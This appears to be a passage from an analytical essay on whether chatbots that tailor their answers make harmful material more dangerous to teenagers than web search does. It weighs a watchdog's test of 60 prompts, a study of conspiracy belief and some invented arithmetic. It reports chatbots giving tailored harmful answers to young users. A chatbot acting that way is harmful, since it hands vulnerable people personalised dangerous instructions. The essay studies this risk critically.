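Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told O'Brien and Ortutay that chatbots are more insidious than the web, even though a determined teenager could find much of the same harmful material there. He said a chatbot turns scattered information into "a bespoke plan for the individual", and people see it as "a trusted companion, a guide". Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media also said that chatbots affect young people differently because their makers design them to feel human.

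A chatbot can write a letter in a particular teenager's voice, while a traditional search engine only finds pages that already exist. A page of search results also shows several sources together, and some may warn against what others recommend. In a chat, the warning and the harmful material come from the same source, so the user may take the warning as a formality.

The second reason depends on how users feel, and nobody has tested it by comparing a chatbot with a search engine. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not run its 60 prompts through a search engine, so its test has no baseline. If a search had turned up equivalent material for 50 of the prompts, the 45 harmful answers in the conversations would look less alarming as evidence that the chatbot makes such material easier to get, though Ahmed's point about personal plans would stand. If a search had turned up equivalent material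 for only ten, the case against the chatbot would be much stronger.

The added danger probably also differs between users. A chatbot may only save time for someone who has already decided to look for dangerous material. It could make more difference to an unhappy, undecided person who would never have searched for such material but mentions the subject during a long conversation. The chatbot's offers to continue matter most for this user, because she doesn't have to think of the next question.

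Companies now build chatbots into search engines, as FitzGerald and colleagues point out, so a teenager who uses a search engine instead of a chatbot may still get an answer from a language model.

### Correct answers benefit too

If adaptation makes answers clearer and more believable, it should do so for good advice as well as bad. For example, tailored conversations with a chatbot have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and in one study of 2,190 Americans the change lasted at least two months, according to the Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Fact-checkers found that 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims were true. The chatbot also supplied a lot of evidence, so the tailoring may not have caused the change, but the result shows that a chatbot can tailor its arguments and still leave people better informed.

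To test this objection with the invented example, suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers are protective, for instance because they persuade someone to see a doctor. If belief rises from 30% to 40% for every kind of answer, readers believe 10 more protective answers and 2 more dangerous ones. The added harm outweighs the added good only if a believed dangerous answer does more than five times as much harm as a believed protective one does good.

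Now suppose that adaptation also turns ten of the protective answers into dangerous ones. Readers then believe 36 of the remaining 90 protective answers and 12 dangerous ones, 6 more of each than before adaptation. Adaptation is then worthwhile only if a dangerous answer does less harm than a protective one does good, which is unlikely for advice about overdoses or chest pain.

The objection therefore gives good reason to adapt the wording while the claims stay the same, but little reason to let a chatbot become less accurate, or more willing to help with something dangerous, depending on who is asking. The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Better advice for thousands of adults with minor ailments doesn't compensate a 13-year-old for a harmful answer, so a developer can have good reason to adapt answers freely for most users while refusing firmly on a few subjects.

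### Would simple wording expose the mistake?

Technical language can hide a bad claim. "The preparation exhibits negligible hepatotoxicity" sounds like a laboratory finding, while "this can't hurt your liver, however much you take" may make the reader wonder whether it's true. A user who understands a claim can also look it up, or repeat it to a parent who knows better. If simpler wording made mistakes easier to see, premises 2 and 4 would work against each other, because adapting an answer to help a beginner understand it would also help her reject it.

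No experiment seems to have tested whether harmful content becomes more dangerous when a chatbot adapts it to the user. Research on simple text in general gives some reason for concern, because readers of plain-language science summaries found the studies more credible and felt better able to judge them.

Simplifying an answer can also remove the details that would reveal a mistake. If an answer says only that a supplement is safe "because studies show it", the reader can't tell whether the studies were on mice, which a longer answer might mention. Readers of step-by-step reasoning noticed missing steps much less often than contradictions or invented details.

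Simple wording probably helps readers spot a false claim most when they already know something that conflicts with it. An adult who has read the leaflet in a packet of painkillers may question "however much you take", but a 13-year-old who has never seen the leaflet may just find the plain version easier to follow. When an answer is accurate but dangerous, there is no mistake to notice, so clear wording only makes the instructions easier to use.
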